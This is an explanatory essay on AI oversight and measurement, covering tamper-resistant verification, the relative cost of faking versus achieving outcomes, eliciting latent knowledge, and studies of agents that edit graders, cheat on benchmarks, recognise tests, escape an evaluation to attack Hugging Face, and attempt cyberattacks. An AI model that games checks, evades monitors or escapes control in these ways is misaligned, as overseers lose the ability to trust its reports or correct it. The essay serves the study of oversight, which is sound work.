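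Their solution is to use the 6502, a 1970s processor, in an Apple IIe home computer. It has 4,237 transistors, while a current processor has billions, so there is little room to hide anything in it, and hobbyists have mapped its entire circuit. Its age also helps, because nobody designing a chip for home computers in the 1970s is likely to have hidden a flaw in it to defeat a warhead inspection decades later.

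The device first measures a warhead that both sides accept as genuine and stores the result as a template. To check another warhead, it sorts the gamma rays it detects into twelve energy ranges and calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the new count in range i and Tᵢ is the template's count. With just two ranges, a template of 400 and 100 and a new measurement of 380 and 120 would give 400/400 + 400/100 = 5. An object passes if the total is below a limit the two sides have agreed. In a laboratory test, the device clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, in 150 measurements of each. A measurement took two to three minutes.

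Kütt and Glaser tested a prototype on ordinary radioactive sources, not warheads. Its detector, power supply and signal converter also need checking, and a dishonest party could replace the old chip with a copy that looks identical. They suggest X-raying the chip to compare the image with the known circuit, and storing the program on punched cards, which people can read directly.

The template is another weak point. If the warhead used to make it is a fake, the device will pass every matching fake and reject real warheads. One way to reduce this risk is to choose that first warhead at random from those already mounted on missiles, while the inspector watches.

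Philippe and Glaser (2014) describe a method that uses non-electronic detectors and reveals nothing about a warhead's design, so the device would contain no secret information to protect. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes supplying a machine and its built-in software separately.

### When the measured party is more capable

Gujarat's factories had little influence over the reformed system because they did not assign the auditors, manage the central fund or supply the colleges' instruments. An AI that helped run a country might do all three.

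Assigning auditors at random stops a plant from choosing a lenient one. It achieves much less if every auditor uses the same AI system to analyse samples and write reports, because the choice of auditor then hardly matters. The software that makes the random choice also becomes a target for manipulation. People could roll dice instead, as election officials do when they select ballots for an audit.

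Paying auditors for accuracy could make matters worse, because the Gujarat formula rewards agreement with the back-check even when the back-check is wrong. If a plant's true reading is 300 but an AI has altered the back-checkers' instruments to read 140, an auditor who reports 140 earns the full bonus, while one who honestly reports 300 loses money.

The approach behind the old chip carries over better. An inspector may not need to match the AI's intelligence if the instrument is simple enough for people to understand completely, and if it or its design is older than the AI. But this works only for simple measurements, such as comparing twelve radiation counts on a 1970s processor, and not for judging whether a country's courts are fair. The AI might also fake the object being measured, which is why the choice of the first warhead matters so much.

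Arms control also has the advantage that two states can usually refuse to continue if they distrust the arrangements, and each has its own scientists. Overseers who depend on an AI for food, electricity and expert advice might be unable to refuse. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the company owners could no longer refuse once they needed the AI's tools to understand what it was doing.

### Outside evaluators for AI companies

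AI companies test many of their own models, which creates a conflict of interest like the one in Gujarat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law to address this. It would require the most advanced developers to assess their models' risks, submit the models to outside tests and accept evaluators inside the company. It would also let the government block risky training. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

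The main argument for placing evaluators inside a company is that they can see how staff choose, run and interpret tests, while outsiders may see only the results the company selects. A waiting period would also give evaluators time to find problems before a new model starts shaping its successor and perhaps the tools used to test it.

Some critics think such plans would serve the companies that propose them. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. For example, large developers could afford to meet requirements that keep smaller competitors out. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, in September, but they may not support every part of the later plan.

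Others think the proposals are too weak. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

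The evidence from Gujarat supports some of these criticisms more than others. The auditors there were certified, yet 29 percent of their readings falsely showed compliance, so certification alone may not achieve much. Who assigns and pays the evaluators matters more, as does whether anyone repeats their tests. A high bar for blocking a model is a more serious weakness, because factories responded to accurate reports mainly when they faced severe penalties. A developer that expects no consequences unless a catastrophe is imminent has less reason to act on an earlier warning.

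These comparisons are limited because a misaligned AI, unlike a chimney, might recognise evaluators and behave well only while they are watching. Evaluators who rely on the developer's models to analyse their results would also share those models' errors, as panels of AI judges do.

### Archives in several countries

A government that punishes its statisticians can usually seize their records too, but it has less power over a copy abroad. If archives are spread across several legal systems, no single court order, coup or budget cut can affect all of them.

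Suppose five countries each hold a copy of North's water records. If the overseer has kept a digest of the records from the day the archives received them, one intact copy is enough to recover the originals, even if the other four have been altered.

Keeping the five archives far apart gives little protection if they share a supplier, because one faulty update to their storage software could damage all five copies. The archives may also have received their records from the same office, in which case every copy contains only what that office chose to send. It would be better for each country to collect some evidence itself, for example by running its own satellites or sending its own inspectors to take water samples.

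People also have to find and read what an archive contains. If researchers search it through an AI assistant, the assistant could leave out an inconvenient report without altering any files. Archives can reduce this risk by keeping a plain index, using simple file formats and printing the most important records.

### Keeping the ability to measure without AI

An overseer who wants to check an AI's measurements needs people and equipment that can work without the AI. They do not have to repeat every measurement, since random checks can expose widespread falsification. For example, two chemists with older equipment could repeat a random share of the water tests from an AI-run laboratory.

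The Gujarat experiment gives a rough idea of whether this kind of checking is worth its cost. Duflo and her co-authors estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including the cost of reducing pollution, and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they stress that these figures are far from definitive. An AI system might make ordinary testing so cheap that human checks look wasteful by comparison, especially if those checks have found nothing wrong for several years.

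Cutting the checks would be hard to reverse, because chemists lose skills they don't use and suppliers stop making old equipment. A laboratory that opens only in an emergency may have nobody who can run the tests well. Regular back-checks keep the chemists in practice, and occasional samples with a known contaminant show whether they would notice a problem.

The chemists can find only what their methods detect. If the AI releases a new chemical that their equipment cannot identify, their tests will show clean water, just as the AI's tests do.

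## Whether faking an outcome can be made harder than achieving it

Almost any measurement can be faked with enough effort, so a measurement is reliable only while the easiest way to fake a good result is harder for the AI than achieving the good outcome. For example, if chemists test whether an AI has cleaned the water, the AI gains from inventing a chemical they can't identify only if that is easier than cleaning the water.

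### Comparing the two costs

Let W be the least effort an AI needs to achieve the outcome, and F the least effort it needs to get the same verdict without achieving it. Effort can include time, money, computing power and risk. An AI that optimizes only for the verdict achieves the outcome if F is greater than W and fakes it if F is smaller.

Suppose cleaning North's water takes 100 units of effort, and three channels check the water, each of which takes 20 units to fake. Faking all three takes 60 units, which is less than cleaning the water. The overseer adds three more channels of the same kind, so faking all six separately would take 120. But all six keep their records in one store, and the AI can seize that store with 70 units, so faking is still easier than cleaning.

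| Arrangement | Cheapest fake | Cleaning the water | Cheaper for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three channels | 60 | 100 | Faking |
| Six channels with secure records | 120 | 100 | Cleaning |
| Six channels sharing one store | 70 | 100 | Faking |
| Six channels, with every record in two separate stores | 120 | 100 | Cleaning |

In the last row, the AI would have to seize both stores, which takes an effort of 140, so faking the channels one by one is easier again. A shared point of attack limits F, as do the common causes of failure discussed earlier. If all the channels share one store that takes an effort of 70 to seize, adding a hundred more channels would not raise F above 70.

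The AI can also use a seized store more than once. If ten tasks take 100 units of effort each and their records all go to the same store, the AI can spend 70 units seizing the store instead of 1,000 doing the tasks. Even if seizing it took 500 units, faking the outcomes would still be easier. To be safe, a shared store has to take more effort to seize than all the outcomes it is used to judge would take to achieve combined.

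Penalties can raise F without adding channels. If faking three channels costs 60 and carries a 25 percent chance of a penalty worth 200, the expected cost of faking is 60 + 50 = 110, which is more than the cost of cleaning the water. This works only while the overseer can still impose the penalty.

The hardest part is estimating F, the lowest cost at which the AI could fake the outcome. If the overseer hires experts to attack the measurement and they succeed at a cost of 150, F is at most 150. If they fail, they may have missed a cheaper attack. F also depends on the AI's position and abilities, not the experts'.

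### The case for hardening sensors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which devised the SmartVault, would prefer a solution that does not depend on keeping F above W, but its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* also makes the case for trying to do so. The plan is to deploy many redundant sensors, study how they could be compromised, and have people attack them to find weaknesses. ARC considers it "kind of insane" to imagine a human rebellion in the modern world succeeding without leaving a trace.

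The defenders could use AI too, both to build sensors and to look for flaws in them. The attacker would then face every other AI system as well as the humans. ARC acknowledges that training trustworthy helpers may be difficult, but thinks there are many promising methods that researchers have not explored thoroughly.

The overseer can also apply a very conservative standard of evidence. They only have to decide whether a particular set of recorded actions and readings *might* result from tampering, so they don't need a sensor that reliably detects a takeover. They can reject anything odd that the AI could have avoided. If a plan for guarding the diamond includes an unexplained delivery to the camera room, the owners can refuse it without proving that the delivery is harmful, because an honest AI could usually offer a plainer plan.

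Many of the most worrying plans involve building another agent to do the tampering. ARC suggests supervising the AI closely for signs of such delegation. Friendly systems could also delegate, by creating agents to defend the sensors.

A less demanding aim is to make sensors so robust that no plan fools them by accident. If one plan in a million would fool the sensors, a search through 1,000 random plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of including such a plan, but a search through a million has a 63 percent chance. Real planners do not search at random, and a planner that favours competent actions will tend to find successful tampering more often. ARC points out that one simple plan, building an agent and telling it to tamper, is always available, which puts a lower limit on the probability of accidental tampering however good the sensors are. The overseer would still need to distinguish plans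 that aim at tampering from plans that aim at the task, which ARC regards as the main obstacle.

### Takeover as the limiting case

ARC has two main objections to relying on hardened sensors. One is that a successful takeover can erase whatever the sensors recorded.

This matters even before a takeover happens, because a planner like the SmartVault's chooses actions by the readings it predicts. During training, what a sensor detected and what the dataset recorded are the same, so the predictor could have learned to predict either one, and we cannot tell which from the training data. They can differ after a takeover, when the AI can write anything into the dataset. If the predictor learned to predict the dataset, a plan that ends in takeover will appear to produce perfect readings.

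The difficulty of a takeover is therefore an upper limit on F for every measurement. More sensors raise this limit only if they make the takeover harder. Digests in newspapers and archives abroad help because the AI has to reach them too. But an AI that controls everyone who might consult an archive doesn't need to alter it.

A takeover also gives the AI control over all future verdicts and removes the overseer's power to punish it. Suppose faking a single verdict takes 1,000 units of effort, a takeover takes 600 and each honest task takes 100. If the AI expects only one task, honest work is easiest. If it expects seven, honest work takes 700 units and a takeover is easier. The overseer would have to compare the effort of a takeover with that of everything people are ever likely to ask of the AI.

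ARC's other objection is that safety would rest on a balance of power. The most capable AI systems would all tamper with sensors if the defenders were not physically stronger. ARC thinks this arrangement would be unstable, since a mistaken assumption or an outside shock could tip the balance. It calls this concern a vague unease that careful study of the risks might relieve. Banks and governments already depend on being stronger than the people who would rob or overthrow them, but those people are normally a small minority. Here the opponents would include the most capable systems in existence.

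### Why a hardened measurement can fail suddenly

ARC warns that repeatedly improving and hardening measurements can produce AI systems that work well for a long time and then abruptly disempower humanity. To see how this could happen, suppose a task takes the first generation of an AI 100 units of effort, and faking it takes 400. Each new generation needs 10 percent less effort than the last to do the task and 20 percent less to fake it.

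| Generations after the first | Cost of the task | Cost of faking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 |
| 4 | 66 | 164 |
| 8 | 43 | 67 |
| 11 | 31.4 | 34.4 |
| 12 | 28.2 | 27.5 |

For the first twelve systems, honest work takes less effort than faking, and every good verdict is true. The thirteenth system fakes the outcome and also gets a good verdict. The earlier verdicts give no warning of this because they do not show how small the gap in effort has become. The rates here are invented, and if the effort needed for honest work fell faster than the effort needed for faking, the measurement would grow safer. Wang and Huang conjecture that capable agents eventually gain more by degrading an evaluation than by working harder, which points towards the pessimistic case.

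Hardening a system can also change which kind of failure comes first. Each time developers fix a trick like the robot hand in front of the camera, they remove another easy, clumsy fake. The remaining fakes have to defeat many channels at once or leave the overseer unable to respond, so the first fake to succeed on a thoroughly hardened system might be a takeover.

This is a reason to count failed attempts to fake outcomes as well as successful ones, though not a good reason to leave sensors weak. An AI may start trying to fake outcomes before it can do so reliably, and those attempts could give a warning that the verdicts do not.

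### How often current agents interfere with grading

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested language-model agents on three tasks that involved improving a machine-learning model. The program that scored the result was in the same workspace as the rest of the code, so an agent could edit it. The agents edited the scoring program in half of the episodes, though nobody told them to.

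The researchers then "locked" the grader by computing the score with a clean copy kept outside the workspace. Tampering with the score no longer worked at all. The median run took about 25 to 31 percent longer, but control runs where the agent changed nothing took only about 2 percent longer.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks that both altered the grader and used the test data during training. When only the grader or only the test data was locked, the attacks on the other still succeeded every time. When both were locked, all 120 scripted attacks on each model failed.

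The rate of one half is weak evidence about current systems. The two models were small and old, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the count included any edit to the scoring program. Both models had a rate of exactly one half, and each of two agent designs supplied half of the runs, so the rate may reflect the designs more than the models. The result for locking is more general, because editing one copy of a program cannot change a score computed from another. But the study did not cover agents that break out of their workspace.

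*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, is a broader test of more capable agents. It gave nine agents tasks in ten categories, such as writing a story for a job interview or locating a photograph from visual clues. Most environments contained a clue that led to a planted answer or another candidate's work. Cheating usually meant reading this material, which is an easier way to fake a result than altering a grader. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

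Honest work had little chance of succeeding on these tasks. In a jigsaw task, for example, the checker rejected the true number of pieces and accepted only a planted number. These rates therefore describe what agents do when honest effort keeps failing, and are probably higher than in ordinary work.

In a separate chess experiment, one sentence in the instructions made a large difference. It originally told agents that the test would measure their ability to beat the best chess programs, which they could not do unaided. When Phan and colleagues changed it to refer to "other players", cheating fell from 90 to 15 percent for GPT-6 Astra and from 30 percent to zero for Claude Fable 5.1. They think the original wording left agents unsure what was expected. The result also fits the comparison between the effort of faking an outcome and the effort of achieving it, because any fake seems easier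 than an impossible task.

Reminders to be honest worked well for some agents and badly for others:

| Agent | Original instructions | With "submit your own work" | With "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and used fewer of those they found. Greater ability apparently made cheating easier. But *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports no clear trend as models became more capable in AISI's own cybersecurity tests, though every model it checked attempted to cheat some of the time. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

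When agents rewrite their own software, later versions can inherit a successful fake. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used a language model to audit the published records of five such systems. The model flagged tampering in 18.3 to 84.6 percent of self-modification rounds, depending on the system. Tampering often persisted through the versions that led to the best-scoring agent.

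The audit did not assess intent, so some of the flagged edits may have been ordinary mistakes. In a test on planted examples, the auditor found 75 percent of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the harmless ones.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

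OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Agents also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected, and calls the incident a "warning shot".

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, and were less interested in stealing answers. OpenAI names searching for solutions online as a primary driver. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI also reports that most agents already had the correct answer. They believed the grader would check how they had found it, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy or deceive the grader. OpenAI's grader did not check this, and the attack did not improve their scores.

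Comparing the difficulty of faking a result with that of achieving it helps explain why the agents went so far. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and METR found that some tasks were impossible. Those 198 tasks were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. If a task is impossible, W is infinite, so any possible fake is easier. Developers can reduce the incentive to fake by removing impossible tasks and giving agents some credit for reporting that they cannot finish.

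Cooperation also reduced the effort each agent needed to fake an outcome. Many agents worked together on general ways to deceive the grader, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. If a general method takes 7,000 units of effort to develop, it isn't worthwhile for one agent whose task takes 100. If 700 agents share the work, each contributes only 10. An overseer who estimates F for a single agent may therefore leave faking far too easy.

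Enough of the record survived for outsiders to reconstruct much of what had happened. METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied about 1,300 transcripts. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated. The investigators also had no record of a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. A more successful attack on the records would have left them with much less evidence.

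In late May, an OpenAI team had already noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was, and the evaluations resumed. On July 19, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that exposed the attack.

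### When a model suspects a test

Developers usually test a system to estimate how often it will cheat. The estimate will be too low if the system recognises tests and cheats less in them.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A Chinese news report on the same findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes behaved differently when someone was monitoring them.

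Suppose an overseer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe system always passes the test. An unsafe system recognises the test with probability t, in which case it behaves well and passes. If it doesn't recognise the test, the test exposes it 90 percent of the time. An unsafe system therefore passes with probability t + 0.1(1 − t).

| Chance that an unsafe system recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a system that passed is unsafe |
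|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% |
| 96% | 96.4% | 49% |

In the last row, a clean result barely changes the overseer's starting estimate of 50 percent. That row is based on a pessimistic reading of AISI's figure, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may be unsure, and may not act differently.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a task that tempted models to cheat, and the effect of adding a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. An overseer who saw only the 7 percent would underestimate the rate without the line by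 a factor of almost five. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Phan and colleagues found no such benefit from suspicion. Agents cheated in 74.6 percent of the episodes in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62.3 percent of the others. But this comparison may be misleading, because an agent that never finds the planted clue has less reason to suspect a test and less opportunity to cheat. Adding a line to otherwise identical instructions, as peralice did, avoids this problem.

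Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 indicated that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer models behaved better than the earlier Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested, and the good behaviour alone does not show which.

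Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence. During an AISI evaluation in July, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to its task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model appears to think the situation isn't real.

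## Asking the system whether its measurements are sound

Tests and sensors examine an AI from the outside, and they fail if the AI can recognise the test or manipulate the sensors. But an AI that picks a plan because of what the sensors will show has to work out what that will be, and why. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it represents about the world, including things people can't observe. If ELK were solved, the owners of the SmartVault could ask the AI whether the footage was real.

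### The argument for asking

The argument that Christiano and colleagues make has five steps:

1. The predictor is accurate. It correctly forecasts what the camera will show after a complicated plan, even if the plan tampers with the camera.
2. An accurate forecast of faked footage depends on the faking. If a thief hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the predictor has to take the photograph into account, so some part of its computation must represent it.
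3. The fact that matters is simple. People understand what it means for a camera not to show what is in the room, even if they could never follow how the thief managed it.
4. Developers can train the reporter, which answers questions from the predictor's internal state, to state this fact whenever the predictor represents it.
5. The owners reject any plan if the reporter says its footage would be false. Such a plan then scores badly however good the footage looks, so the search gains nothing by tampering.

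An honest reporter would remove the AI's incentive to attempt tampering, whereas an ordinary alarm detects tampering after the AI has attempted it. The owners would not need to understand how the tampering worked.

The second step may fail because the predictor may never work out what happens to the diamond. Once the photograph covers the lens, the footage is the same whether the diamond stays or goes. The owners should therefore ask about the camera as well. The predictor might also have learned that a certain type of plan leads to good footage without representing why. Christiano and his co-authors have no formal definition of what a model "knows". They concentrate on clear cases, in which part of the AI's computation closely tracks a fact and this improves its predictions.

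The reporter also only has to answer questions that already make sense to people. If a chair looks the same as it did a minute ago, the reporter has to determine whether nothing happened to it or someone replaced it with a copy. It doesn't have to explain how the replacement worked. This makes the problem easier, but such a reporter might not reveal influences that people have no concept of.

Most of the difficulty is in the fourth step.

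### Two reporters that agree in training

The obvious way to train the reporter is to have a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, and to reward the reporter for giving the same answers as they do. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things people can't follow.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* states what the predictor represents. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the actions and the predicted footage would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

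Suppose the owners ask both reporters whether the diamond is still in the vault:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A weak AI locks the door and the thief gives up | Yes | Yes |
| A weak AI lets the thief take the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A weak AI hangs a crooked photograph over the lens, and the thief takes the diamond | No | No |
| A strong AI swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames | No | Yes |

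The training data can include the first three cases, which people can label correctly, but not the fourth, which they would label wrongly. The two reporters therefore get the same score in training, and the data doesn't determine which one the developers end up with. If they get the human simulator, the search again favors actions that fool people.

Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and overlook the tampering in 20 of them, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels, but the translator matches only 9,980. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, and using an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong. They consider labelling errors a lesser problem, because training could produce the simulator even if every label were correct.

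### Why better labels may not help

Developers could look for cases that people can label correctly but a human simulator would get wrong. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observers check only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing wrong. A direct translator gets this case right, but a reporter that imitates the observers does not.

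But a reporter that imitates an unusually thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws, also answers correctly. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

AI assistants could teach people more physics, so that the reporter would have to imitate better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a neural network may discover useful facts with much less computation than discovering them in a form people can understand. In the worst case, the predictor could still represent some attacks that even the best-informed person can't follow.

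### Withheld and hypothetical sensors

Developers might also improve the labels with extra sensors. They could train the predictor on the camera footage alone, then install a seismograph and show its readings only to the labellers. If the seismograph records footsteps while the camera shows an empty room, the labellers may realise that something is wrong. A reporter that imitates someone who saw only the footage would then give the wrong answer.

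The Alignment Research Center describes a human simulator that gets around withheld sensors. It predicts the readings of all the sensors, including the withheld ones, and works out what a person would conclude from the full set. This may take little extra computation. The AI might notice the seismograph or infer its position from what the owners have done before. If it is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can assume the sensor is there. The highest-scoring plans would then fool the seismograph too.

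The owners could limit the training data to recordings made before they installed the new sensors. That would hide a particular microphone, but an AI that has learned much about human society has also learned that people can build microphones. The labels also leak information about the withheld sensors, since they now depend on what those sensors recorded.

Another proposal is to ask about sensors that nobody has built. Developers install many different sensors at random and train a model, called Predict+, to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They can then ask it what a camera inside the pedestal would show. An AI can't tamper with a camera that doesn't exist, and the developers can ask about as many hypothetical sensors as they like.

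Every sensor in the training data was real, so Predict+ may have learned to predict which reading the dataset pairs with a given description. If it represents that there is no camera in the pedestal, a description of that camera in the dataset suggests that something odd has happened, perhaps a typing error, and the predicted reading could be meaningless. Making the model assume that the camera exists may not help, because it has strong evidence that the camera does not.

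It's also unclear what a hypothetical sensor "would have shown". Suppose the AI searches the vault and tampers with every sensor it finds. If there had been a camera in the pedestal, the AI would have tampered with that too, so the accurate prediction of what the camera would have shown is a falsified picture. Like ARC's other counterexamples, these are worst cases.

### Asking for an ideal judge's answer

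A related proposal replaces hypothetical sensors with hypothetical judges. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for ideas about ELK and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups them by the counterexamples that apply to them. Several contestants suggested training a model on the answers of increasingly careful judges, numbered 1 to N, and then asking it to answer as a judge numbered far above N. ARC's objection, which resembles the one to Predict+, is that no such judge ever gave a real answer, so nobody knows how the model will respond to a number that high.

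Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried a small version of this idea. A language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Each problem came with a description of how suggestible the evaluator was, and this suggestibility, s, determined the basic reward:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
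| The user is right | The larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| The user is wrong | s | 1 |

If s is above 1, agreeing with a wrong answer earns more than rejecting it. The researchers trained the model with values of s between 0.5 and 1.5, then told it that the evaluator was not suggestible at all. It wrongly agreed 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without the descriptions. Descriptions assigned at random gave no improvement, so the benefit came from their content. But the method was unreliable, because three of the nine training runs failed to break the habit of agreeing.

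This result is encouraging, but the test differs greatly from the SmartVault. Whenever s was below 1, honest answers already earned more during training, so the model only had to continue a pattern it had seen. In the SmartVault, if the diamond were swapped undetectably, no evaluator in the training data would reward the true answer.

### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the informal worry about human simulators into theorems. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they call an answer *truthful* if it is true. If the question is about a variable Y, the answer y is truthful exactly when Y = y. An answer is *honest* if it is the AI's best guess, which means that, given what the AI observes, its own model of the world assigns no other value a higher probability:

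P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations), for every other value y′.

They illustrate the difference with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee, also honest, has perfect linesmen but overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them.

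Under certain technical conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with enough information gives honest answers exactly when it gives truthful ones. If someone could always check the truth, rewarding true answers would then also reward honesty. But the reward comes from an evaluator that may be wrong. In the model, the AI earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An *evaluation simulator* is an AI that always gives the answer the evaluator believes, which generalises the human simulator to evaluators that may not be human.

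### The engineer who checks the code

In one of the paper's examples, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 programs have a bug that appears only on 29 February. The engineer always misses this bug but judges everything else correctly. The AI can detect the bug.

| Programs used in training | Reward for honest answers | Reward for the engineer's answers |
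|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Only the 950 that the engineer judges correctly | 950 | 950 |

With all 1,000 programs, the engineer makes what Friedl and colleagues call *learnable mistakes*. An evaluator makes these if, in some training situation, the AI's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. The theorem is that every AI that gets the highest possible reward in training is then dishonest. This follows because the reward depends only on matching the evaluator, so in those situations the answer that gets the most reward is one the AI believes to be false.

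Random mistakes don't have this effect unless they are very common. Suppose the engineer misses the leap-day bug 40 percent of the time, in no predictable pattern. The AI then receives an average reward of 0.6 for reporting the bug and 0.4 for calling the program correct, so it does better by being honest. If the engineer misses the bug 60 percent of the time, the rewards are reversed and the AI does better by calling the program correct.

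The developers could remove the 50 misjudged programs so that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator would then both earn the full score of 950. After training, a user submits another program with the leap-day bug. The honest AI calls it faulty, but the simulator calls it correct because the engineer would.

The second theorem assumes that the evaluator never errs in training but would err in at least one situation outside it. The goals "give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" then lead to the same answers in training, so an AI that always pursues the second can earn full marks. If the training method might produce any AI that earns full marks, it might produce this one.

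### What the theorems rule out

The second theorem shows that developers can't be certain of getting an honest AI if they give feedback only on its behaviour and their training is *indifferent* between equally capable AIs. Training is indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one.

Most of the conclusion follows from this definition. If training could produce any fully capable AI, and an evaluation simulator is one, then training could produce an evaluation simulator. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title in two ways. It does not establish how likely training is to produce an evaluation simulator. A method that produced an honest AI 999 times in 1,000 would still count as indifferent if the developers couldn't exclude the other outcome. It also does not rule out methods that use the model's internals to favour honest AIs, which Friedl and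 colleagues leave to future work.

The theorem on learnable mistakes is stronger because its conclusion is that dishonesty is certain, not just possible. But it applies only to an AI that does as well as possible in training, and real training usually stops short of that. It also assumes the AI's answers affect nothing except its reward, which is reasonable for labeled past cases but not once a vault's owners start acting on the reporter's answers.

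Both theorems assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, each with an agreed name. A predictor that represents atoms but nothing that corresponds to a diamond doesn't fit this assumption. Christiano and colleagues call this problem *ontology mismatch*. Friedl and colleagues point out that if the AI's model contains nothing that matches the question, it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Dropping the assumption would not restore the guarantee, because a method that always worked would also have to work in the simpler case where the variables match.

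### Giving training a reason to prefer honesty

Developers can make training more likely to favour a direct translator over a human simulator by penalising features that they expect the simulator to have. For example, a penalty on complexity should favour the translator, because the simulator seems more complicated. It needs a complete model of how people reason, whereas the translator only needs something like a dictionary.

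Christiano and colleagues object that the translator could keep growing as the predictor becomes more complex. Suppose a human simulator always takes 1 million parameters. The translator might take 100,000 for a simple predictor but 10 million for one that represents a room as a vast number of atoms, and the penalty on size would then favour the simulator. A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, though they found this counterexample less conclusive.

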